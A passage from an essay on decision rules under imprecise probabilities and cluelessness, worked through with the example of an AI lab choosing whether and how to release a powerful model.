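Maximality permits an option unless one alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the representor. Here it permits all four options. Broad release, staged release and withholding are each best somewhere in the probability range, so no alternative is better than any of them across the whole range. Vetted-only release is also permitted because no single alternative is always better. Staged release is no better than vetted-only release below 0.325, withholding is no better above 0.35, and broad release is no better below about 0.517.

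E-admissibility, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability function. It therefore excludes vetted-only release and permits the other three options.

Under Gamma-maximin, the lab chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values for the four options are −4, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The 0 is for withholding the model, so the lab withholds it.

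A Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, broad release scores 0, staged release 1, vetted-only release 0.3 and withholding 0, so the lab chooses staged release. A single estimate of p = 0.5 gives the same four scores. Every release option's expected value rises with p, so its lowest value is at p = 0.3, its highest is at p = 0.7, and the average of the two is its value at p = 0.5. The lab would choose staged release for any weight on the highest value between about 0.08 and 0.68.

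Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility can conflict directly. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Gamma-maximin picks a sure gain of 2.35, but E-admissibility rules out that option because it isn't the best bet at any probability in the range.

### What evidence buys

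Suppose the lab pays for a survey of how fast banks and hospitals repair serious flaws, and the results raise the lower bound for G from 0.3 to 0.4 without changing the upper bound. Under every function, staged release is now worth at least 0.4 units, so it beats withholding, and it also beats vetted-only release by at least 0.3 units.

| Rule | p from 0.3 to 0.7 | p from 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
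| Maximality | all four options | broad or staged |
| E-admissibility | broad, staged or withholding | broad or staged |
| Gamma-maximin | withholding | staged |
| Equal Hurwicz mix | staged | staged |

The survey's value depends on what the lab would have done without it. If the lab would have withheld the model, switching to staged release has an expected gain of between 0.4 and 2.2 units. If it would have chosen staged release anyway, the survey affects only how confident the lab feels.

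The width of the range is a poor guide to whether evidence will matter. Raising the lower bound from 0.3 to 0.34 narrows the range by a tenth, but it rules out both withholding and vetted-only release because the bound is then above 1/3. Narrowing the range to between 0.32 and 0.58 removes more than a third of it but leaves the verdicts of all four rules unchanged, because the ranking of the options still changes within it. The earlier news about repaired flaws moved the range to roughly 0.46 to 0.82 and hardly narrowed it, but would also rule out withholding.

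To choose between staged and broad release, the lab needs evidence about the upper bound of its probability range. If that bound fell below 0.571, staged release would beat broad release under every probability function in the set, and with a range of 0.4 to 0.55, all four rules would choose staged release. Such evidence would not change the choice of a lab that follows gamma-maximin here, because all its release options do worst at the lower bound.

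Troffaes points out that narrowing the set of probabilities never makes a new option permissible under maximality or E-admissibility. It can under Gamma-maximin, which usually picks one option even in complete ignorance and can switch to another when evidence arrives, as it did in the table.

The calculations so far assume that the lab's choice doesn't affect the probability of G. Suppose instead that every function assigns G a probability 0.1 lower under broad release than under the other options. The expected value of broad release falls to 20(p − 0.1) − 10, or 20p − 12, where p is now the probability of G under the other options. Staged release is then better whenever p is below about 0.714, as it is under every function. The lab could therefore rule out broad release without learning more about how likely G is. Forecasters with limited time may do better to study how the options differ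 than to narrow the range for G.

### Too permissive or too cautious

Maximality permits vetted-only release even though, under each probability function, some other option is better. Troffaes shows that a lottery can expose this weakness. If the lab chose staged release with probability 1/3 and withholding with probability 2/3, the lottery's expected value would be 2p − 0.667, slightly better than vetted-only release at every p. Once a lab may randomise in this way, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options. Boards rarely decide by lottery, but if benefits and harms grew in proportion to the number of users, a staged release to a third as many people would have the same expected value.

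A more serious complaint is that maximality rules out too little. One commenter on the LessWrong question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision* expects it to leave nearly all options incomparable and therefore permissible. Suppose a lab has to choose between broad release and withholding, and its range for G is 0.49 to 0.95. The expected value of release then runs from −0.2 to 9, so maximality still permits withholding. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks this kind of incomparability leads to paralysis. One response, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that imprecise credences are meant partly to represent incomparable options, but this doesn't help the lab choose.

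When the decision rule permits either choice, as it does with a range like the lab's, whoever sets the burden of proof effectively decides whether a model is released. A regulator that may restrict a release only when restriction is better under every probability function will almost never act. If a developer may release a model only when release is better under every function, few powerful models will come out.

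*A note against the maximality rule*, an August 2026 entry in an Effective Altruism Forum competition, raises a related objection. Suppose someone's probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Maximality permits them to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing. The note objects that the rule uses only the two ends of the range and ignores the fact that most of the range favours the pause. The rule needs only the ends because, as a matter of arithmetic, an option that beats another at both ends also beats it everywhere in between. The rule does ignore how much of the range favours the pause, but taking that into account requires some way of weighting the probability functions, and this could end up averaging the range to a single credence.

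The contributor also suggests preferring an action only if its worst case is better than the alternative's best case. Troffaes calls this interval dominance and shows that it excludes even fewer options than maximality does. After the lab's survey, staged release ranges from 0.4 to 2.2 and vetted-only release ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The intervals overlap, so interval dominance excludes neither option, even though staged release is better under every function.

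Mogensen thinks maximality may still be the best rule, because it doesn't add a preference where the functions disagree. He objects to E-admissibility partly because it lets the comparison between two options depend on which other options are available. Vetted-only release is E-admissible against any one of its three rivals, but not when all three are available. He adds that E-admissibility can't account for the popular preferences in Ellsberg's urn, since no single function favours both of the bets people prefer. This objection is weaker if people make the two choices separately, because the rules always agree when there are only two options. Under every function, at least one rival is better than vetted-only release, which seems a good enough reason for a lab to drop it.

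Gamma-maximin has the opposite fault. It treats the most pessimistic expected value as correct, which Mogensen thinks rationality may permit but surely doesn't require. It also leads to odd reversals, as when the cautious forecaster, following this rule, wanted the coin ticket before hearing from the rival's employee but would have refused it after either report.

The lab's choice under gamma-maximin also depends on the assumption that withholding has no effects. Withholding may do harm too, for example if rivals catch up while defenders have had no practice with such a model. Suppose this harm would be a loss of one unit if G is false and nothing if G is true. The lowest expected value of withholding is then −0.7, and a lab using gamma-maximin would choose vetted-only release instead. A lab that follows this rule will tend to favour whichever option it has examined least for possible harms.

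### Outliers and sequences

All these rules can give a few unusual functions a lot of influence. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare each function under maximality and E-admissibility to a committee member who can veto ruling out an option. If the lab added a single function with p = 0.3 after the survey, withholding would become permissible again under both rules, and gamma-maximin would again require it. The opposite policy, permitting an option only if it is best under every function, would leave the lab with no permissible option. A lab that builds its set from a panel therefore needs a good reason for including each extreme answer.

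The Hurwicz rule uses only an option's lowest and highest expected values and ignores those in between. Suppose three causal models give option A expected values of −1, 3 and 4, and option B −1, 0 and 4.1. If the lowest and highest values are weighted equally, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.55, so the lab would choose B even though it is much worse under the middle model. The rule also takes each option's highest value separately. Broad release does best if G is likely, while an emergency repair fund does best if G is unlikely, so the rule may compare two values that can't both be correct because they assume different probabilities of G.

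A simpler approach is to use the midpoint of the range. A reader in the discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* says they would weigh the ends equally and use 25% if a forecaster gave a range of 10 to 40% without explaining when each end applies. But the midpoint depends on whether the range is expressed in probabilities or odds. In odds, the same range runs from 1/9 to 2/3, and its midpoint corresponds to a probability of 28%.

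Critics also object that a slight change in the set of probabilities can abruptly change maximality's verdict. The discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* includes a call for rules whose outputs vary continuously with the set. A board could use such a rule to see how strong the case for each option is, but it would still need a cut-off to act on the result, as it would with a single estimate.

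Both permissive rules also cause trouble in sequences of choices. They allow someone to refuse each of Elga's bets and so miss a certain gain, and similar freedom makes money pumps possible. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, follows Sarah Moss in thinking that a person facing a choice should identify with one precise credence, while keeping the imprecise belief behind it, rather than use a special decision rule. A lab could then act on p = 0.5 while still reporting 0.3 to 0.7, but it would need a reason for choosing 0.5 and a reason not to choose a different number next month.

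A lab can avoid some of these problems by choosing a plan for the whole sequence at the start. For example, it could start with staged release, widen access if the lower bound for G rises above 0.571, and withdraw the model if the upper bound falls below 1/3. Each change would be the best option under every function if the values in the table still held and the lab could withdraw access.

### Settling for good enough

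Planners who deal with floods, climate and other long-range problems often look for plans that do reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the best plan for one forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND developed one such method, called robust decision making.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, a 2000 study by David Robalino and Lempert on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers simulated many energy users responding to policy and to one another, and compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two. They used data and theory to set plausible ranges for the uncertain quantities, and searched for a manageable sample of futures, which came to 1,611. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision. In each future they measured each policy's regret, which is how far it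 fell short of the best policy for that future. The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and if the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned from using them. The final step is to look for futures outside the sample in which the recommended policy fails.

The lab's regret at each value of p is how far its chosen option falls short of the best one. Regret is at most 1.8 units for staged release, 3.3 for vetted-only release, and 4 for both broad release and withholding. A lab that wanted to minimize its maximum regret would choose staged release.

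The method also encourages people to invent better options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of planners who test flood walls against many futures and use the results to think of new designs. Similarly, if faster monitoring let the lab stop a staged release sooner, halving the loss when G is false from 2 units to 1, the expected value would become 5p − 1. That is at least 0.5 throughout the range, so staged release would beat withholding under every function without new evidence about G.

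Robust satisficing is a decision rule based on this approach. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso propose in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) that people should ask what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In Mogensen and Thorstad's version for imprecise credences, people choose the option whose expected value is good enough across the largest part of the representor. The table shows how much of the lab's range passes the test, if we measure the range by its width in p.

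| Lowest acceptable expected value | Broad | Staged | Vetted-only | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The lab withholds if it only wants to avoid expected harm, chooses staged release if it wants at least one unit of good, and chooses broad release if it wants two. Under this rule, much of the disagreement shifts from the probability of G to what counts as "good enough". This may still be progress, since a board can debate its standards openly and a regulator can set them in public.

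Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to defend settling for a good enough option over choosing the one that is best across the largest part of the range. Staged release is best across about 60% of the lab's range, broad release across 32% and withholding across 8%. Now suppose the lab lists two nearly identical staged plans, each slightly better than the other on half of that 60%. Each is best across only about 30%, so broad release wins. Approval voting avoids this problem by letting voters approve any number of candidates. Similarly, if any number of options can count as good enough under the same probability function, the two staged plans don't split the 60%.

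This defence requires a fixed standard. Regret doesn't provide one, because adding an option can change how far the others fall short of the best. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

Their rule has to measure how much of the set supports each option, and they worry that this reintroduces precise probabilities. A probability distribution over the functions would average them to a single credence. They reply that a probability distribution has to range over possibilities of which exactly one is true, whereas no function in a representor needs to be the true one. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they find the worry harder to answer when planners count possible futures instead of probability functions, since exactly one future will happen. Even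 if the reply works, the percentages in the table depend on measuring the range by its width in p, and a different scale would change them.

### Planning for several futures

RAND's more recent advice on AI applies the same idea to preparation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and recommend using them to construct scenarios instead of optimising around one estimate. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely, because it would be serious and responding to it would take preparation. Governments could similarly prepare for several AI futures by investing in technical expertise, systems for tracking AI progress and the ability to test models.

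These investments are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so they suit a regulator that can't narrow its range. The regulator must still decide whether to allow a particular release. Of the lab's four options, only withholding never has a negative expected value, but it gives up as much as 4 units if G is likely.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks alone or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against responding automatically when a threshold is crossed, since AI has passed many supposed milestones without any dramatic change in policy. For a lab, the useful triggers are those that would move its range of probabilities past a point where the best option changes. A new benchmark record may not do this, even if it reveals a lot about the model,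 because it may provide very little evidence about whether hospitals can repair their software in time.

Scenario planning can involve the same pessimism as gamma-maximin, but less visibly. People often argue that we should prepare for fast progress because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues reply that unneeded precautions also do harm, for example by favouring large companies or leaving research undone, and that people easily overlook this harm because it is spread out and hard to measure. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing would justify almost any precaution.

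### Why trust a heuristic?

Defenders of robust satisficing might present it as a practical rule of thumb instead of a theory of rational choice. Some simple heuristics do work better than elaborate calculations, but whether a heuristic works depends on where people use it, so this defence needs evidence of success in similar conditions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is too new to have a record on outcomes decades away. The studies they cite examine how today's decision makers use and perceive its tools, not those long-run outcomes. Evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty doesn't help much either, because it doesn't favour this method over other alternatives.

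They conclude that any appeal the rule has for long-term policy must come mainly from intuitions about good choices, though they allow that there could be indirect evidence. A lab could collect such evidence by recording what each rule recommends for a series of releases, then checking how quickly rivals caught up and defenders repaired their systems. To compare the rules fairly, it would also need to estimate what would have happened under the options it didn't choose. Even if one rule did clearly better over two years, that might be due to conditions that won't last, such as a small number of leading developers or attackers who are slow to use new tools.

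## When do indirect effects leave us clueless?

Every rule for choosing with a set of probabilities needs a value for each option. The lab assumed that a broad release would do 10 units of good if G is true and 10 units of harm if it is false. To replace those figures with real ones, its forecasters would have to add up effects that continue for centuries, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this even roughly.

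### A drop in the ocean

The philosopher James Lenman published the best-known version of this doubt in 2000, as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, who told a priest that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

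Ordinary acts also have enormous effects, because they change who is born. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

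MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out an objection to consequentialism. Many important acts, and a very large number of trivial ones, change who will exist. Their foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences, so if rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that too changed who was born afterwards. Since we can tell that he acted wrongly, the argument goes, consequentialism must be false.

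Rejecting consequentialism doesn't remove the difficulty. As Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. A board that also cares about rights and promises still has to ask whether a release will do good.

### What cancels and what doesn't

J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act probably grows with each generation. The mathematics of random walks also counts against others' expectation that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an act has n later effects, each independent and equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Ignoring its sign, the total has an average size of about 0.8√n, which is 8 units for 100 effects and 80 units for 10,000. The chance that 10,000 such effects cancel exactly is less than 1%.

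Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But people can still choose by expected value, and the indirect effects cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If the probability is q in each case and the dictator would do h units of harm, the expected harm is qh either way.

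This argument relies on a version of the Principle of Indifference: if someone's evidence is symmetric between several mutually exclusive claims, they should give each the same credence, assuming that one of them is true. Lenman and many others reject the principle because it gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, as in the earlier puzzle about whether to spread probability evenly over the months a rival takes or over its speed.

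Greaves replies that this problem of multiple partitions refutes only an unrestricted principle of indifference. Medical statisticians often use a form of indifference when they start from a "flat" prior, and few people reject their doctors' advice for that reason. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks indifference clearly works in the case of the old lady, since every story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping.

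Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), answers Lenman differently, using statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have reason to adopt strategies based on them. Her argument is more reassuring about acts that people have repeated many times, such as saving lives, than about frontier releases, which have few precedents.

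Greaves uses the term *simple* cluelessness for cases like the old lady's. A lab faces it when deciding whether to announce a model at nine or ten in the morning. The choice will change who is alive in 2300, but the lab can safely ignore that effect.

### Reasons that don't match

The harder cases are those of *complex* cluelessness. Greaves gives three conditions for a choice between two acts, A and B:

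1. There are some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's.
2. There are some reasons to think that B's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. The standard estimate of its effectiveness counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But a child who survives also adds to the population and may have children later, though parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. According to Mogensen's review, many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death prevented.

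Even if researchers settled this, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put pressure on wildlife and may make poverty harder to reduce, but larger populations have also produced more inventions, and extra lives may be valuable in themselves. The nets could have political effects too. The political scientist Emily Clough worries that when foreigners pay for health services, citizens demand less from their own governments.

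Indifference doesn't help here, because the reasons on the two sides aren't symmetric. In the old lady's case, we can swap the two acts and get an equally plausible story, but if we swap "more people" and "fewer people" in the research on invention, we get a claim that the evidence doesn't support equally well. Greaves adds that no remotely plausible principle requires a credence of 0.5 in every claim with inconclusive arguments on both sides.

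A commenter on an online forum gives the AI example whose range of credences Shulman found too convenient. Jane is deciding whether to join DeepMind's safety team. She is confident that speeding up AI development would be bad, but her credence that taking the job would speed it up ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose that speeding AI up does 10 units of harm, slowing it down does 10 units of good, and her safety research does one unit of good either way. If p is the probability that she speeds AI up, the expected value of taking the job is 11 − 20p, which ranges from 3 at p = 0.4 to −1 at p = 0.6, so she has no verdict on whether to take it.

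If her research were worth three units, the range would be 1 to 5 and she should take the job, even though she would know no more about its effect on the pace of AI. Conflicting reasons about indirect effects therefore leave someone clueless about what to do only when the possible indirect harm is large enough to outweigh the direct benefit.

### Does a release speed up a race?

A release could speed up or slow down a race between AI developers in several ways.

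| What the release affects | How it could speed up the race | How it could slow the race |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' technology | Rivals use the model in their research or train on its outputs | Some companies buy access instead of building their own model |
| Rivals' beliefs | They see what is possible and attract investment to match it | They stop fearing a secret lead that might be larger than the real one |
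| Governments | They fund national competitors | They restrict the next model |
| The lab itself | Sales pay for the next training run | Serving customers uses chips that could train the next model |

These reasons meet Greaves's first two conditions if the speed of the race matters to the long run. They also aren't symmetric, since we have no reason to expect rivals' training on a model's outputs to speed up the race by as much as a new law would slow it.

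It is less clear whether forecasters can weigh the reasons. They could at least express most of them on one scale, as how many months sooner or later the next generation of models arrives. They could then compare how quickly rivals matched earlier models that were public with how quickly they matched those that stayed private. The comparison would be weak, since there are few cases and labs don't withhold models at random, but studying it should still narrow a forecaster's range of credences.

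Those months are harder to value. If powerful systems arrive sooner, institutions have less time to prepare. But the developer that gets there first may be more careful than the one that would have led a slower race. No record of past races between AI developers shows which effect matters more over a century. The third condition therefore applies much more clearly to the long-run value of a release than to its effect on rivals' schedules, where forecasters could score their forecasts within two years.

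### Why an impartial donor might grant a wish

Mogensen turns complex cluelessness into an argument about choice. He compares the malaria charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The argument runs as follows:

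1. An impartial donor cares about all the consequences of a gift, however distant.
2. Long-run effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts.
3. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and ambiguous to support a single probability function, so the donor should have a representor.
4. That representor is wide enough to include at least one function under which Make-A-Wish does more good.
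5. Maximality requires the donor to prefer one gift only if it is better under every function.
6. So the donor need not prefer the malaria charity. Nor need they prefer Make-A-Wish.

The second step depends on how many people could live in the future. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On the same figures, a gift that saved one child but raised the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand trillion would do no good on balance. Nobody can rule out that a gift would raise or lower the risk by that much.

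The fourth step is the most doubtful. Mogensen admits that he can't prove it, because there is no accepted theory of which functions a body of evidence allows. He relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share, and puts the burden of proof on those who don't. He concludes only that we can't rule out maximality, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct.

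With only two charities, the argument doesn't depend on maximality, because E-admissibility gives the same answer. The two rules could give different answers when there are more options. Suppose Make-A-Wish ranks above the malaria charity under some function because population growth counts as very harmful. A family-planning charity would presumably rank even higher under that function. If every function that ranks Make-A-Wish above the malaria charity ranks some third charity higher still, E-admissibility rules out Make-A-Wish, while maximality may still permit it. A lab can use the same reasoning. If a broad release looks harmful under some function mainly because rivals would train on the model's outputs, the best option under that function may be to release the model with strict limits on copying rather than withhold it.

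Someone who thinks that welfare matters less the later it occurs will reject the argument's second step, though most moral philosophers oppose discounting welfare like this. Others might find the conclusion so implausible that they infer one of the premises must be false, even if they don't know which. Mogensen has some sympathy with this response, but it works only where people are already confident about the answer, as many are about malaria nets. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence that releasing a powerful model is better than withholding it.

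### Just use your credences

Greaves describes a sceptical response that rejects the third step. Like the subjectivists, the sceptic thinks people should settle on precise credences however they can and then maximise expected value. On this view, complex cluelessness is not special, and discomfort about it has no rational basis. Greaves thinks this response may be right.

Greaves explores ranges of credences to explain the discomfort, and finds that maximality doesn't explain it well. If both options are permissible, the choice resembles that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good meals. Most people would pick one and feel no unease. Greaves prefers the idea that each option is permissible on some ways of making the belief precise and impermissible on others, so there is no determinate fact about whether a person may choose it. Someone who wants to act permissibly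 then has no definite guidance.

But she also notices that the three conditions apply to everyday decisions, such as whether to have children or which job to take. They also apply when governments decide whether to go to war. Most people make such decisions with some arbitrary judgement and don't feel paralysed. So either the discomfort about charity is excessive, or the three conditions don't identify its source.

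This comparison should reassure a lab only a little. A lab that publishes a model's weights imposes the risk on everyone and can't take the weights back, whereas people who choose a career bear much of the risk themselves and can often change course. These differences are reasons to be careful, but they don't show that the lab's credences should be imprecise.

### Fragile credences

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis argues that what looks like an imprecise credence is usually a precise one that more thought would probably change. Suppose a donor thinks about the long-run effects of malaria nets for five minutes and concludes that they balance out. Lewis accepts the precise estimate, and thinks the donor should act on it if they had reached it after a thousand years of thought. But he thinks it is a mistake to stop after five minutes when so much depends on the answer.

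Further thought can be valuable to the lab. Suppose its forecasters give G a probability of 0.55, which makes broad release worth 1 unit and withholding worth zero. They expect a month of study to move their credence to either 0.35 or 0.75, with equal probability. At 0.35 they would withhold the model, for zero units, and at 0.75 they would release it, for an expected 5 units. The average is 2.5 units, which is 1.5 more than releasing now, so the study is worth 1.5 units minus any loss from the delay. If they expected the study to move their credence only to 0.54 or 0.56, it would be worth nothing, because they would release the model either way.

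Lewis redraws Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases according to whether more thought could improve our guess. In simple cases we already know it won't, since nobody will ever work out which hand movements prevent hurricanes, but in complex cases it might. Whether economic growth is good in the long run is a very hard question, but he thinks studying it is a better use of research time than slightly refining the estimate of how many deaths bed nets prevent.

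He also thinks representors make it too hard to reach a conclusion, partly because of inertia. Even if a systematic review found that malaria nets increase population growth, a reasonable representor could still include a function that stayed below 0.5. It is also unclear which representor anyone has. Under some that fit Mogensen's description, a month of careful thought would be enough to favour the malaria charity, while under others the question would still be undecided after centuries.

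His positive case rests on forecasting. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that an EU country other than the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country did. Across many such questions, his Brier score averaged about 0.23 and the median forecaster's about 0.32, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5. Someone whose range of credences in a referendum included values above 0.5 could not have said that betting against it at even odds was better than not betting.

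This shows that quick guesses about politics can be better than chance. But Lewis based his 10% mainly on how rarely such referendums happen, and there is no similar frequency for the effects of AI releases over a century. He replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates, for example when judging how much a rumour about a White House official should change the odds that the official is dismissed. That is true, but those forecasters find out within months whether they judged well.

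Lewis's advice is still useful to a lab whether or not its credences are precise, because it directs research towards the questions that could change the decision. The advice is less helpful when the lab has to decide. Lewis would have the lab act on its best guess, however fragile, because a guess with even a slight tendency towards the truth is better than a coin toss. A defender of imprecise credences would answer that nobody knows whether a guess about the year 2200 has even that tendency.

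### Can the lab leave out the pessimists?

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the most important decisions today depend mainly on the far future. One of their examples is spending on AI safety. They take no position on whether credences should be imprecise, but they deny that a reasonable representor would be wide enough to defeat their argument.

Greaves and MacAskill describe what someone would have to believe for spending on AI safety to do less good than spending on malaria nets. Suppose the expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by 0.001% of its value. The money would then save 10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives for every $100. At GiveWell's 2018 estimate, $100 spent on nets would save about 0.022.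 Greaves and MacAskill think it would be unreasonable to hold these beliefs as precise credences, and that no reasonable representor contains even one function on which AI safety work does so little. They admit that the second claim is less clear than the first.

The figure of 0.001 lives also leaves out Jane's worry that the work does harm. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is probably true as a best guess. But to exclude every credence function on which the funding does harm, they need the much stronger claim that nobody could reasonably think backfiring more likely. The size of the future also raises the stakes of both success and backfiring. If $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a slightly higher chance of causing one, the expected result is an enormous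 loss. Mogensen doubts that there is good evidence that projects aimed at the long run achieve their goals.

A lab can't use this reply to justify a release, because Greaves and MacAskill are discussing money that people spend specifically to reduce risk, while companies also release models to earn revenue and keep up with competitors. Withholding a model for safety reasons is closer to their example, but the arguments about secret leads and in-house use are reasons to think it could backfire too.

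Another option is to accept the wide representor and change the decision rule. The commenter who invented Jane suggests comparing actions over separate periods. The rule favours A over B if A does more expected good under every function over some period, and there is no period over which B does more under every function. A staged release might pass this test if it would be expected to help defenders over the next two years under every function, and the functions gave conflicting results for everything afterwards. Many people do decide this way. But the rule would favour an action with a small expected benefit in the first two years under every function, even if 99 functions out of 100 gave an expected disaster in the third.

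### An unstable line

All of this assumes we can tell simple cases from complex ones. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If Yim is right, indifference may not answer Lenman's objection even for everyday choices.

Some choices seem to leave us clueless only once we learn more about them. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to launch a model on Tuesday or Wednesday. At first the two days look interchangeable, and the lab can ignore the long-run effects of its choice. Then it hears that a rival plans to launch on Wednesday. Going first might push the rival to rush out a more powerful model, or it might persuade the rival to wait and run more tests. The lab now has different kinds of reasons for each day and can't assume they cancel out. If the range of possible harm is large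 enough, the lab can no longer judge which day is better.

A forecaster with precise credences would instead update on the news and choose whichever day now looked better. A forecaster with a range could reply that the news made the question harder. Lewis's more practical test is whether a few days of work would probably change the answer. The lab could ask people who know the rival how it has responded to earlier launches. If that didn't help and there was nobody else to ask, Lewis would treat the remaining uncertainty much as Greaves treats the old lady's, and the lab could choose the day on other grounds.

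## Can releases be compared if some effects have never been thought of?

The lab can ask people who know the rival only the questions it has thought of. In the examples so far, the lab had a list of possible outcomes and was unsure how likely each one was. But a release could also have effects that nobody has thought of. Other effects will be listed only in outline. "Institutions adapt", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in how good they are. Both problems are forms of unawareness.

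Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in a 2025 series of essays that unawareness leaves impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant, with no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. In 2026 he restated the argument as three premises.

### Three premises

The normative premise is that, to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences of both actions, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough for A to seem sensible or follow a good rule of thumb.

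The conceptual premise is that when our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect our idealised selves to rank A above B, below B or level with it. DiGiovanni denies that we should assign precise expected values anyway, or that we must always make a best guess about which action is better.

The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions, once we count all their effects over all time. Unawareness is therefore one source of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

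The conclusion doesn't apply to every kind of reason, such as reasons to keep promises, tell the truth or look after family. It also doesn't apply to every aim. DiGiovanni accepts that people can sensibly decide to eat a sandwich, because they understand how food affects them and have eaten many sandwiches safely. He thinks we have neither that kind of understanding nor that kind of track record for judgements about the whole future.

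### Putting a value on a vague outcome

DiGiovanni proposes comparing options under these conditions by what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. A forecaster begins with the hypotheses they have thought of, such as "AI systems take control from humans", and adds a single catch-all hypothesis that covers every possible future the list leaves out. Each hypothesis is coarse, so the forecaster writes several more specific versions of it. In one version of an AI takeover, the systems treat other sentient beings well, and in another they care about nothing of value.

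Each version, f, gets a value, v(f). Since the forecaster can't say exactly how likely each version is under a given option, they use a set of probability distributions. For each distribution p in the set, the expected value of option A is

EV(A) = the sum, over all versions f, of p(f given A) × v(f)

The unawareness-inclusive expected value of A is the set of all these results. A is better than B only if A's expected value is higher under every distribution, which is the comparison maximality uses.

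Suppose every distribution gives an AI takeover a probability of 0.1, and a takeover could happen in two ways, which the forecaster values at 1 and 0. If the better one could account for anything from a tenth to nine tenths of that probability, a takeover contributes between 0.01 and 0.09 to the expected value, depending on the distribution. The forecaster is sure how likely a takeover is, but doesn't know how good or bad it would be.

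DiGiovanni applies a simplified version of this model to a piece of AI safety work. He divides the long-run future into four types and estimates how the work would change the probability of each. The table gives one of his examples, in which only the value of a future run by benevolent humans changes, from 2.0 to 0.2.

| Future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution with the lower value |
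|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
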